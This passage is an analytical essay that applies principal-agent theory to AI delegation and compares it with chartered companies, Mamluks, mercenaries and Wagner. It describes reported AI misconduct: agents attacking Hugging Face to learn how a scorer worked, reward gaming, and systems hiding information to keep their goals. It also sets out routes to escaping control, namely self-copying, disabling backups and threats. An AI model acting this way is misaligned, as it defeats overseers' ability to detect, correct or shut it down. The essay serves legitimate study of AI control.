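The amount of slack depends on the organisation as well as its principals. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) compared sixteen United Nations institutions and found two ways that an organisation's characteristics lead to slack. The conduct of the European Commission in the eurozone crisis of 2015 and of the World Health Organization in the 1990s suggests that states regain control more easily when the organisation is not fragmented, they monitor it centrally, and they can credibly threaten to cut its budget.

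Principals sometimes delegate to agents who disagree with them. When wealthy donor states wanted a joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS, six international bureaucracies condemned the idea and vowed to stop it. The donors still asked officials from those bureaucracies to set it up. A government's decision to rely on an agent, human or artificial, is therefore weak evidence that the agent shares its aims.

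### When an agent has reason to comply

Suppose an agent could divert something worth G to its own purposes. The principal catches it with probability p. If caught, the agent has to give back what it took and also loses L, which might be a fine or a job. On average, the agent gains (1 − p)G − pL from the attempt. It has no reason to try if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G / (G + L).

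With G = 10 and L = 40, the principal needs to catch 20% of attempts. With L = 5 it needs to catch 67%, and with L = 0 it needs to catch every attempt. The formula also explains the case of the company that ran 100 copies of a model and caught half of all thefts. Copies that stood to lose 30 points would have stayed honest at any detection rate above 25%, but the company would have needed a rate of 83% to keep copies honest if they stood to lose only 2 points.

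If detection is poor, the penalty must be large. At a 5% chance of detection, an agent that could gain 10 must have at least 190 to lose. Few agents own that much, so the principal may have to give the agent something worth keeping, such as a job that pays more than the agent could earn elsewhere. Economists call this extra pay an agency rent.

The agent's beliefs matter more in this formula for software than for people. The p is the chance of detection that the agent expects, so a system that believes nobody is watching may misbehave while it is being monitored. Believing that it is monitored does not always prevent misbehavior. The Hugging Face agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and many responded by attacking the company to find out how the scorer worked. Others thought they had already disqualified themselves, so their L was close to zero.

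The principal may also be unable to take back what the agent took. An AI system that has copied secrets to a server abroad keeps them after it is caught, so it complies only if the expected penalty, pL, is at least its gain, G. If G is 10, the principal needs to catch 25% of attempts when the penalty is 40, and even certain detection will not deter the system when the penalty is 5.

### Instructions that leave gaps

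The simplest way to avoid these problems would be a contract that specified what the agent should do, and what it would earn, in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that real contracts are almost never complete. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts are incomplete because people cannot imagine every case, writing down all the cases they can imagine costs too much, and courts cannot verify some things that matter.

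Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards developers use to train AI systems have gaps for the same reasons that human contracts do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle round the targets without finishing the race. On this view, such gaps are routine, and better design will reduce them but not eliminate them. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. For example, a contract for peas does not need to say that rotten ones don't count. An AI system would have to learn to fill gaps in the way the other party would expect.

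In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) discusses how the law has dealt with delegation, using the example of a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open what the agent may sell, to whom, and how. American common law requires a human agent in this position to interpret instructions reasonably, tell the principal about important facts, and act loyally. Because of the duty of loyalty, the principal does not have to forbid every possible abuse. An agent may normally appoint subagents only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents.

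These rules describe quite well what one would want from an AI system, but they do not make a system follow them. In Kolt's view, getting an AI system to observe a duty of loyalty is, on some level, the problem of aligning it. The standard American summary of agency law also excludes computer programs for now because it treats them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", a legal version of the view that AI is an instrument.

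Gaps in instructions also raise the question of who decides what they leave open. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park 2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that chooses which options managers see and how to describe the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if the managers still sign every decision. This need not involve slack, since the system may choose the options the managers would have chosen. If it chooses differently, requiring their signature offers little protection.

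### Whether pay and punishment work on AI systems

In economists' models of delegation, the agent wants money or leisure, and the principal can offer or withhold them. Kolt doubts that these models apply to AI systems. Fines, prison and a bad reputation will not deter a system that does not value money, freedom or other people's opinion. Developers could train a system to value these things, but that could create the conflicts of interest that the penalties were meant to control. A system that cared about its own money would have a reason to take its client's, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

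Shutdown, the obvious penalty, works only on a system that wants to keep running or has a task it wants to finish. Another standard remedy is to sell the whole project to the agent, who then keeps all the profit and so has an incentive to work well. This requires an agent with money of its own, which AI systems generally do not have.

Incentives may also be irrelevant. Kolt notes that AI systems often do harm because they are not good enough at an unfamiliar task, as when a customer-service program gives wrong information about a company's policy. Incentives would not have stopped the agent that deleted a researcher's email after losing track of her instructions.

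Developers have an advantage over employers because they can retrain an agent to change its goals. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that a system that expects its reward to be rewritten may withhold information to keep its present goal. Correcting the system would then again depend on detecting that it is hiding something.

Deterrence also assumes that the agent considering a theft is the same one that will suffer for it. Copies of a model may not care what happens to one another, as the example of the 100 copies showed. Companies also replace models, so a system that behaved well last year because of a threat may have a successor that never learned of the threat.

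### Whether more capable agents cost their principals more

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described how people might lose control without a sudden takeover. AI systems would get very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints to the police, and these goals would diverge from what people care about. Some systems would also come to seek influence, because training tends to favour systems that do well by its standards, and influence-seekers would game those standards. Eventually an automated company might take the money it manages for itself.

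The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's scenario did not fit what economists know about delegation. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) he accepted that AI systems would earn some rents, but thought it plausible that losses from bad agents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. The scenario seemed to him to require losses so large that people would end up far worse off than if they had never delegated.

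Hanson listed factors that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or can coordinate. Economists had not found that intelligence was one of them. Their models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, yet these agents extract only modest rents. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king who needs people to run his kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that stupid ministers would serve the king better, and suspected they would serve him worse. He argued that anyone who thought AI was different should have to show why.

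Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* with examples of real young rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, who probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Economists mostly study employees and managers who work under courts and police. Armstrong argued that Hanson's conclusion depends on such institutions being able to detect and punish abuse by AI systems.

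A list of deposed children does not show that a gap in ability was the cause. As one reader replied, that would require comparing how often advisers deposed children and adults. But Armstrong's examples are enough to show that agents' gains can be modest in a well-policed economy without being modest where there are no police. In the deterrence condition, institutions supply much of both p and L.

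Christiano has since said that his scenario does not require unusually high rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, save them, and later use the accumulated wealth and influence against people's wishes. Most of the damage would come after the job was over, and economists who measure what an agent gains on the job do not try to predict what it will do with those gains. If this is right, Hanson's evidence is compatible with Christiano's fear.

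The evidence is also thinner than the size of the literature suggests (Hanson counted 234,000 papers that mention the term). Very few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, and their results depend too heavily on details of the task to give a general estimate of the rents of AI systems. Economists also nearly always assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, even if not what it will do. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett considered an AI system in charge of the climate that has a catastrophic option its owner never thought of. He concluded that the usual finding of modest rents is little guide to such a case, and mainly shows that economists have not been very interested in it. Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists who found that this mattered would already have had good reason to model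 it.

Hanson seems right that ability alone does not make an agent disloyal, and a capable agent with the right goals is worth having. But economists model intelligence as better reasoning about a fixed list of actions, whereas a more capable AI system may also have a longer list. It may find more valuable things to divert, which raises G, and better ways of hiding them, which lowers p. The principal would then catch a smaller share of attempts, even though it needs to catch a larger one. Competition between AI systems could offset some of this, since it is easy to copy a rival system that does the job for less. Competition would help much less if the competitors were copies of one model that helped hide one another's diversions.

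### More than one principal

Economists usually assume a single principal who sets the terms and can change them. An organisation that buys access to a commercial AI system lacks this power, because the vendor has already trained the system to follow certain values and the buyer can adjust only the prompts and the workflow around it. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the organisation hands its judgement to a system whose limits the vendor has set.

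Park shows how firm those limits might be with a simple model. Let the vendor's training allow a system to move only a certain distance from its default recommendations, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the system recommends an option in a proportion q of runs by default, then the distance to an even split is

½ ln [1 / (4q(1 − q))].

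This comes to 0.51 for a system that recommends the option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. A user with a good reason to prefer the other option may therefore be unable to get the system to recommend it, however carefully they write the prompt.

In experiments with 20 business decisions, the version of Meta's Llama model with such training was much less willing to change its recommendation than the version without it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were at least as rigid, but outsiders cannot compare them with versions that lack that training, so the evidence about the cause is indirect. The scenarios were also hypothetical and written by Park.

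A buyer might well describe this rigidity as slack, even though the system is doing what its other principal, the vendor, wanted. Governments that rely on private companies' models need to know whether a system refuses an order because its developer trained it to or because it has a goal that nobody intended. They can take up the first kind of refusal with the developer, but that will not work for the second.

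### AI systems as one another's principals

In many products, one AI system now divides up a job and hands the parts to others. Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should study these arrangements as principal-agent problems too, mostly because the supervising system lacks information. Each subordinate sees material that the supervisor does not. The supervisor cannot read a subordinate's intentions from its weights and often sees only a summary of its reasoning. Reading everything might fill the supervisor's context window and would remove most of the benefit of delegating.

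Some AI systems have reportedly shown goals that conflict with their principals', mostly in simulated settings. Researchers call the covert pursuit of such a goal scheming. Rauba and colleagues classify a system that misbehaves now and hides it as a case of hidden action, and one that behaves well until people trust it as a case of hidden information. Hidden action calls for better monitoring or payment by results, while hidden information calls for tests that a bad system would fail even if it were well disguised.

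The weak point is again the agent's motives. The argument for assuming a rational agent is that developers train AI systems to maximise an objective. But a system trained this way need not have that objective as its goal, or any settled goal. The remedies suggested for study include reputations, tournaments and credit scores, which work on people who want to be hired again. The gold miner's bonus worked because he wanted the money, and nobody knows what would motivate a subordinate AI system in the same way. The claim about information holds up better. It applies even to systems with no goals of their own, because a supervisor that cannot see a mistake cannot correct it.

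### Why rival states delegate too much

Suppose a government could let an AI system direct its air defences without an officer approving each shot. If it had no rivals, it would weigh the time saved against the risk that the system would do something unwanted, and might well keep the officer. But if a rival has removed its own officers, waiting for approval could lose a battle. The government then has reason to delegate more, which gives the rival reason to go further too. Once both have done so, neither is much faster than the other, but both carry the extra risk. This is a security dilemma in which the dangerous step is loosening control. The payoffs in such races also depend on how likely each side thinks a disaster is.

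Rivalry makes the deterrence condition harder to meet. Checking takes time and staff, so governments in a hurry will check less, which lowers p, the probability of detection, just as the systems gain access to more valuable things. Some of the harm from slack also falls on other countries, for instance when a system breaks into a foreign company's network, and a government has little reason to count that harm in full.

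An agreement to keep people in charge of firing decisions would leave both sides better off, but compliance would be hard to verify. Each government could keep an officer who formally approves every shot but has only two seconds to do it. Inspectors would find an officer with formal authority, even though the AI system was in practice making the decisions.

### When slack becomes independence

Hawkins, Lake and their co-editors define delegation as a revocable "grant of authority", a phrase Büthe singles out in his review of their book, *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*. An agent that takes liberties is still an agent as long as the principal can revoke its authority. Slack becomes independence when the principal can no longer revoke that authority and still function as a firm or state.

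The cost of switching off an AI system can grow over time. In a hypothetical case, a port uses an AI system to schedule ships, and the system diverts computing time worth $5 million to a purpose of its own. In the first year, the port could return to its human schedulers for $2 million, so it would. Ten years later, the schedulers have retired and switching the system off would cost $300 million in delayed ships, so the port would tolerate any loss below that amount. The system has a great deal of slack but is still an agent, since the port could pay the $300 million if it had to. If switching the system off would close the port for good, the system would be independent of it.

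This kind of dependence can develop without bad intent. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe how an administration that lets its own expertise lapse makes delegation harder to reverse, so that early success leads to a later loss of control. They also cite political scientists who found that an agent much more competent than its principal can end up with the upper hand. In their UK survey experiment, descriptions of efficient AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. When the descriptions stressed risks such as dependence, both fell sharply. The survey measured how people felt, not whether officials could still switch the systems off.

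A system is independent in the sense meant here only if its principal depends on it and it is doing something the principal does not want and would stop if it could. Dependence alone is not enough. The port also depends on electricity, but the power grid has no purposes that conflict with the port's. A system may itself make revocation harder, for example by copying itself elsewhere, disabling backups or making threats. Such behavior is better evidence that the system is a strategic actor than dependence alone.

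By this standard, the agents of 2026 had not crossed the threshold, since OpenAI could shut them down and carry on. Banks that plan for working without their AI agents are trying to limit the disruption from shutting them down. Governments may find this harder, because a state that switches off its military AI while its rival does not becomes weaker relative to that rival. Rivalry can therefore push a state across the threshold even if the AI system does not change.

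Companies and armies that acted for a state have crossed the same threshold. Once an agent crosses it, the threat of dismissal adds nothing to L, and a principal that cannot recover what the agent takes gains little from catching it. The principal can then only offer the agent something it wants or fight it.

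## Chartered companies and hired armies that became independent powers

On the last day of 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with the East Indies. Their East India Company eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population, and it often fought wars without asking the government that had chartered it. Rulers have delegated armed force to companies, slave soldiers and hired captains many times. Because we know how these arrangements ended, they are probably the best evidence of how an agent that oversteps its authority becomes an independent power.

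### A company with its own army

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, call the East India Company and its Dutch counterpart "company-states", an idea they also develop in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). Private investors owned these companies and wanted profits, but the charters also let the companies raise armies, make war and peace with non-European rulers, collect taxes, mint coins and punish criminals. Rulers gave away these powers because seventeenth-century governments had unreliable revenue, few officials and too little military reach beyond Europe to do the work themselves. The merchants wanted their own soldiers because they were cheaper and more reliable than paying others for protection, and could also be used against competitors.

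Fair Observer's *Corporate Power* (2025) describes the companies as carrying out mercantilist and imperial policy and raising the state's flag over the lands they conquered, which makes them look like instruments of the state. Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) gives many cases that do not fit this description. In 1622 the English company helped Persia take Hormuz from the Portuguese, although England and Portugal were at peace. The English government had to consider whether this was piracy. The company paid the king and the lord high admiral £10,000 each as their share of the prizes, and kept the trade. When Britain and France went to war in 1744, their companies pressed for neutrality in the East, but failed largely because the naval commanders would not cooperate. Between 1748 and 1756, when the two countries were at peace in Europe, the English company fought the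 French in India.

Many of the companies' other battles coincided with European wars. But a rival who knew only what the British government wanted would have predicted the British company's behaviour badly, both when it fought and when it tried to avoid fighting.

The company could also pressure the British state. In 1761 British forces captured Pondichéry, the main French settlement in India, and the company's governor at Madras claimed it as company property. The army and navy officers there refused to hand it over. The governor then threatened to stop paying for the upkeep of the king's troops, and the government gave in. From then on the company received any territory that government forces took in India, in return for repaying the cost.

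### The taxes of Bengal

In June 1757 the company's army, under Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and the company replaced him with a more cooperative ruler. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Until then it had relied mainly on trade, with capital raised in London. It could now pay soldiers out of Indian taxes and use them to win more land to tax. Phillips and Sharman report that land taxes came to supply most of its income.

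The grant also gave the company a source of authority outside Britain. When members of Parliament questioned its right to govern territory, its defenders answered that the emperor had granted it the land as a farm, for which it paid him an annual rent. Elsewhere, it held Bombay from the English Crown and Madras from Indian rulers in return for revenue, and in the Carnatic, in south-east India, the official rulers stayed in office only as long as the company allowed. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, complained that this muddle caused difficulties in all negotiations with foreign nations.

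Distance made the East India Company hard to supervise. A letter from London to Bengal took around six months, so a governor could start and finish a war before anyone in London heard about it. Distance also made it hard for the company's directors to control their own staff. In 1683 the company's garrison at Bombay imprisoned the deputy governor and ran the town "in the name of the King" until a royal warship arrived.

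Parliament was supposed to control the East India Company, but many of its members had a financial interest in the company. The historian William Dalrymple estimates that about 40% of members owned its shares and about one in 20 sat on its board, according to Common Dreams. In 1767 Parliament also required the company to pay the government £400,000 a year in return for keeping its territorial revenue, and ministers came to regard the payment as a permanent source of income.

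### How Parliament recovered control

The East India Company's lack of money gave Parliament an opportunity to regulate it. The company's conquests brought in taxes, but it also had to pay for wars and administration, and by 1773 it could not make its annual payment and had to borrow £1.4 million from the government. That year Parliament passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general for Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about governing India.

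The company protested that interference violated its property rights. The government replied that the purpose of all property was "the good of the community". In 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control, whose six members came from the king's Privy Council. The board supervised the company's civil and military government but not its trade, and could send orders to India in the company's name.

Parliament removed the East India Company's remaining powers in stages. In 1813 it limited the company's monopoly to tea and the China trade and declared the Crown sovereign over the company's territories. France and the Netherlands recognised this a year later. In 1833 Parliament ended the monopoly altogether, leaving the company to govern India on Britain's behalf. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territories and its army, which had exceeded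 200,000 men at its peak. Parliament dissolved the company in 1874.

Phillips and Sharman explain the timing mainly by changes in the cost of ruling. European wars spread to Asia and became more expensive, while European states learned to govern at a distance with salaried officials chosen by examination. Once a government could run India itself, it no longer had to tolerate a company that ran it badly. An Independent Institute review of *Outsourcing Empire* adds another cause, the rise of a uniform, state-centred international law that left no room for the companies' special bargains with local rulers.

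The East India Company was an independent power in India for several decades, but it never quite became one in Britain. Its owners and directors lived there, its charter came up for renewal, and the state could have survived without it. Even so, the state took 85 years from the Regulating Act to recover control.

### The Dutch company

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, had 150 merchant ships, 40 warships, 50,000 employees and 10,000 soldiers, according to Fair Observer. It kept attacking the Portuguese for a year after the Dutch state ratified a truce in 1641. Its directors claimed conquests for the company more openly than the English did. In 1644 they told the States-General, the Dutch parliament, that places captured in the East Indies were private property, which they could sell to anyone, including the king of Spain.

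The Dutch state never challenged its company as the British Parliament did, partly because the same men often held office in both. A 1622 pamphlet complained that shareholders who appealed to the magistrates, the admiralties or the States-General found the directors sitting there too. For most of the eighteenth century, the company spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. The state never brought its agent under control, but after almost two hundred years it outlasted the company and took over what was left.

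### Slave soldiers trained for loyalty

Medieval Muslim rulers tried to get loyal soldiers through training. From the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs, who distrusted their tribal allies, bought foreign boys, many of them Turks, and raised them as elite troops known as Mamluks, Arabic for "those who are owned". *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an essay that compares them with AI systems, describes 10 to 15 years of training in warfare, administration and Arabic. By the end a recruit had converted to Islam, and the sultan freed him and gave him income from land. To keep the Mamluks from accumulating power over generations, rulers barred their freeborn sons from the corps and returned each Mamluk's land to the state when he died.

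Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt in the 1240s, feared his relatives and trusted his slave soldiers, the Mamluks, more. He bought about a thousand Turkic boys and housed them together on an island in the Nile. In 1249 Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army, and al-Salih died while the crusaders were advancing. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and a few others concealed his death and ran the state with the Mamluk commanders. The Mamluks played the decisive part in defeating the crusaders and capturing Louis.

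Al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to claim the throne, and he threatened to purge the senior Mamluks. On 2 May 1250 they killed him.

The Mamluks had served al-Salih until he died and saved his state afterwards, so their training had not obviously failed. But a Mamluk was loyal to the master who had bought, trained and freed him, and that loyalty did not pass automatically to the master's heir. The threatened purge also removed their reason to obey, because the commanders stood to lose their positions even if they did. Turanshah had no other force that could protect him from them, and because they had grown up together in one barracks, they could organise a conspiracy without much difficulty.

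The Mamluks at first ruled through the old dynasty. They made the widow head of state, then appointed a commander and named a child from the dynasty as sultan. They also took over the purchase and training of new slave soldiers, so they could replace themselves without anyone's permission. Their state lasted 267 years. *al-Mamluk Takeover* counts 47 sultans with an average reign of 5.7 years. The sultan Qalawun and his descendants held the throne for most of the period from 1279 to 1382, so its claim that this turnover prevented any family from founding a dynasty is too strong. The rule against inherited power had worked while a ruler above the Mamluks enforced it.

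### Hired captains in Italy

Italian states of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries hired armies on contract, under captains called condottieri. A city could hire as many experienced professional soldiers as it needed for a few months or years. But cities gradually came to rely on these troops, and the captains knew it. The English captain John Hawkwood took a bribe to leave the pope's service for that of Florence. When peace left him unemployed, he ravaged the countryside until the Florentines renewed his contract at higher pay.

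Francesco Sforza went much further. The last Visconti duke of Milan died in 1447 without a male heir, and the citizens declared a republic. They needed an army against Venice, so they hired Sforza, the dead duke's son-in-law, who hoped to succeed him. He beat the Venetians in September 1448, made a deal with them a month later, and turned on Milan with their support. He cut off the city's food until hunger and unrest brought down the republic, and in 1450 he entered Milan as its duke.

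Machiavelli, who served the Florentine republic half a century later, drew a general argument from such cases. In *Machiavelli's take on mercenaries*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Alexander Lee explains that Machiavelli considered every kind of captain dangerous. An incompetent captain ruins his employer by losing, while a competent one seeks power for himself by harassing his employer or interfering with the employer's plans, so hiring a better captain does not help. This is an early version of the worry that more capable agents do more harm to their principals, and it comes from a setting with no courts or police above the parties.

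Loyal captains are a problem for the argument. Florence commissioned a painting of Hawkwood for its cathedral, despite his earlier behaviour, and Venice put up a bronze statue of Erasmo da Narni in Padua. Machiavelli answers in *The Prince* that Hawkwood won no great victory, so nobody could tell whether he was faithful, and that if he had won one, Florence would have been at his mercy. He has a point, since obedience from an agent with no chance to rebel is weak evidence of loyalty. But if every loyal captain counts as untested, no amount of loyalty could refute the argument.

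Machiavelli recommended a citizen militia, which would fight less well than mercenaries but more faithfully. That weakness became clear in 1512, when Spanish troops routed the Florentine militia at Prato and the republic fell. He advised states that had to use mercenaries to be ruthless. Florence had executed its general Paolo Vitelli in 1499 without proof that he had done wrong, and Machiavelli thought such cruelty justified if it made the state safer. He did not consider how a loyal captain might respond to an employer who killed generals on suspicion.

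### Companies and hired troops that stayed subordinate

These cases are famous because they ended badly for at least one side. Most delegations of force attracted less attention, and leaving them out would make rebellion look like the normal result.

The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal also founded trading companies, but would not give up control of them. French kings promised investors a monopoly, control of management, secure capital, limited liability and the right to sell their shares, then broke every promise. Nobles who owed fines could pay them by buying shares, which suggests that the shares were hard to sell. The Danish company, founded in 1616, had too little capital and soon depended almost completely on the king. The Portuguese Crown threatened converts from Judaism with the Inquisition if they did not invest in its Brazil company, which paid one dividend before it closed.

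These companies stayed obedient. In 1754, for example, after the French and British companies had fought through Indian allies for years, their directors ordered a settlement because the cost alarmed them. The French government had decided that fighting the British in India was against its interests, and its company had to make large concessions. But according to Phillips and Sharman, the same tight control kept investors away, which made the royal companies weak. Rulers found it hard to have a company that was both obedient and effective.

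The Dutch West India Company was effective for a time, capturing the Spanish silver fleet in 1628 and paying its shareholders a 75% dividend. Then it tried to conquer Brazil, which cost more than it earned, and from 1631 it needed subsidies from the Dutch state. After a government expedition rescued its last strongholds in Brazil in 1646, it depended entirely on the state's military support. The company had ample military force and operated far from home, but it lacked the money to be independent.

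The Hudson's Bay Company is the most instructive exception. From 1670 it had the usual sovereign powers over a huge part of North America, a steady income from furs and very little supervision. In 1741 its agent fired a volley across the bows of two Royal Navy ships that had come to spend the winter. Yet the company never became a rival to the state. It traded with indigenous peoples more than it fought them, had few soldiers, and needed the navy's help against the French. The Crown did not depend on its money either, since the charter asked for only two elks and two black beavers whenever the monarch visited. When Britain wanted firmer control of the region to keep out the United States, the company gave up its powers for £300,000 and a share of the land, and continued as an ordinary business.

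The Dutch East India Company also kept some control over its distant employees. It used bonuses, promotions, careful accounts, searches of supply ships and interception of private letters to keep them honest. The English East India Company relied more on letting its employees trade on their own account and buy its shares. Neither method eliminated corruption, but Phillips and Sharman argue that both companies managed their employees better than the Portuguese state did in Asia, where officials on three-year appointments mostly enriched themselves.

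Hired troops usually stayed subordinate too. In the American War of Independence, Britain hired about 30,000 German soldiers from their princes. Thousands deserted or stayed in America after the war, but they never turned on Britain as a group. The princes received the money, their own officers commanded the regiments, and the men had neither the income nor the political support in America to act alone. By Thomson's account, the trade in mercenaries flourished for about five centuries, and states began to restrict it around 1800 mainly because a state whose subjects fought in a foreign war could no longer credibly claim to be neutral. This suggests that hired armies had not regularly overthrown their employers.

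### Wagner's mutiny

A recent failure involved the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. NDU Press (2019), the US National Defense University's publisher, reported that the Russian oil firm Evro Polis had hired Wagner to capture Syrian oil fields from Islamic State, under a policy that rewarded such firms with drilling rights. Wagner thus had its own income, and its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had commercial interests in several countries. During the invasion of Ukraine, Wagner grew much larger and recruited heavily from prisons.

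In June 2023 the Russian defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's separate command. On 23 June he turned his men against the ministry. They occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without a fight and sent a column towards Moscow. He called it back the next evening under a deal that the president of Belarus had negotiated. He died in a plane crash two months later.

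Wagner had armed force, unity and a leader with a motive, as the Mamluks did in 1250. But President Putin said the state had fully funded it, spending more than 86 billion roubles in a single year, and the defence ministry supplied its ammunition. The regular army did not join the mutiny, but much of it did little to stop the mutineers, so the outcome may have depended on Prigozhin's decision to turn back as well as on Wagner's weakness.

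### Enabling conditions

The table gives rough ratings of eight cases on five conditions. The ratings for the companies cover the period when each was most active as a military power.

| Case | Own revenue | Control of force | Distance from oversight | Ruler's dependence | Able to act together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | Large | Own army | Great | High | Mostly | Own wars; Parliament regained control by 1858 |
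| Dutch East India Company | Large | Own army and fleet | Great | High | Mostly | Own wars; bankrupt by 1800 |
| Mamluks, 1250 | Land grants | Decisive | Small | Very high | Very | Took the state |
| Sforza, 1448–50 | Some, then Venetian support | Decisive | Small | Very high | Very | Took the state |
| French royal companies | Little | Some | Great | Low | Under royal officials | Stayed subordinate |
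| Hudson's Bay Company | Steady | Little | Great | Low | Yes | Sold its powers |
| German regiments in America | None | Some | Great from their princes, small from Britain | Moderate | Under their princes' officers | Stayed subordinate |
| Wagner, 2023 | Some, but mostly state money | Strong | Small in Russia | Falling | Yes, without allies | Mutiny failed |

Distance seems to give agents more slack but hardly affects whether they take over. The Mamluks and Sforza seized power from close by, where their rulers could watch them, while the Hudson's Bay Company operated far away for two centuries and remained a business. The large trading companies used distance to fight their own wars, but did not try to replace the government at home.

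Similarly, revenue kept the two East India companies going without their governments' help, and losing it brought them under government control or destroyed them. But an agent about to seize a state needs only enough money to get through the crisis, because afterwards it will have the state's taxes.

In both takeovers, the agent had decisive force and could act in unison, and the ruler had no adequate substitute for it. Wagner met only two of these three conditions. Russia needed it less in June 2023 than it had the previous winter, and a regular army stood between Wagner and the government.

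Eight cases are too few to establish a rule. Knowing that an army overthrew its ruler makes it easy to conclude that he depended heavily on it, so the dependence column may partly restate the results. The companies are also not independent cases, because governments and merchants copied successful ones. Connections quotes Phillips and Sharman's description of the company-state as a "transferrable template". Finally, nobody has compiled a full list of hired armies and chartered companies, so the table can't be used to estimate how often they turn on the governments that hired or chartered them.

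### Who has compared these cases with AI

*al-Mamluk Takeover* makes the most direct comparison with AI systems, half in jest. It treats the Mamluks' training as an attempt at alignment, and compares the return of their land at death to a language model's context window because both limit how long an agent's influence lasts. The Mamluks' takeover of recruitment is likened to what AI researchers call autonomous replication, the ability to make and maintain copies without human help. More seriously, the essay argues that the Mamluks did not need superhuman intelligence. They "just needed to be better at their jobs than anyone else" and to stick together in a crisis.

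That point fits the table well, but the comparison with alignment is looser, because the Mamluks' training did produce roughly the loyalty that al-Salih wanted. His mistake was not arranging for them to be loyal to his successor as well. An AI system could fail in the same way if its developer trained it to obey a particular leader or company that later lost power. But researchers worry at least as much about systems that never acquire the intended goal, and we can learn little about those from the events of 1250.

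Most other writers compare the East India Company with technology firms, which leaves AI systems as instruments. In an August 2026 New York Times article, Dalrymple argued that large technology companies were gaining similarly unchecked power through political spending and closer ties with the military. As an example, he cited the US Army's 2025 decision to commission executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels. He acknowledged that the firms have no armies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an international law review essay, grants that technology giants may lack the company's economic and military power but suggests that their cultural and political influence is greater. Fair Observer contrasts the East India Company's size with that of OpenAI, which had about 3,000 employees in 2025.

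Dalrymple concluded that "states can master corporations" and that today's governments have the tools to do so but lack the nerve. The company's history supports the first claim, but Britain could replace the company because it had learned to do the company's work. Governments that want to control the firms they depend on for AI may need similar expertise. But controlling a firm would achieve little if the firm could no longer control its AI systems. In 1784, Parliament could control the company through its directors because they could still direct most of their staff.

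### Where the comparison with AI fails

The agents in these cases were human, and other people knew roughly what they wanted. Shareholders wanted dividends, Hawkwood wanted a contract and Sforza wanted a duchy. Knowing this made settlements possible. When the Crown took over India in 1858, it let the East India Company's shareholders keep their capital and dividends, and the Hudson's Bay Company accepted cash and land. A government facing an AI system with a goal that nobody intended might not know what to offer, or might offer something the system valued only as a means to keep fighting.

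Human agents also had families and homes within reach of the people they served. The East India Company's directors were subject to British courts, and its officials generally hoped to retire to Britain with their fortunes. The German soldiers in America had relatives under their princes' rule. Family ties could help an ambitious agent too, as when Sforza's marriage strengthened his claim to Milan. An AI system has no obvious counterpart to these ties, and a developer who tried to instill one would be relying on the same training methods that might have produced the unwanted goal.

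The Mamluks' numbers were also limited, because training one took at least ten years and the corps depended on a continuous supply of boys from foreign slave markets. Someone with enough computers can copy an AI model almost immediately, and every copy has all the skills of the original. But the Mamluks kept their own horses and weapons, while AI systems run on computers and electricity that other people own. Until copies are running somewhere else, a developer that can cut the power has more control over its AI system than al-Salih's heir had over the Mamluks.

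Officials in London could not supervise Bengal because letters took months. An engineer can inspect a data centre at once, but an AI system may do a great deal in the time it takes a person to read a report. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was largely over before OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity.

Human agents who seized power usually needed the people they conquered. The Mamluks lived off Egyptian peasants and Sforza off Milanese taxpayers, so neither had any interest in a country without people. *al-Mamluk Takeover* calls the coup of 1250 "a civilizational upgrade" because the Mamluks went on to defeat the Mongols and make Cairo rich. The Egyptians who paid for those wars may have disagreed, but they survived. AI systems that could run their own power stations and factories would not need human labour or taxes, so this history gives no reason to expect the same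 restraint from them.

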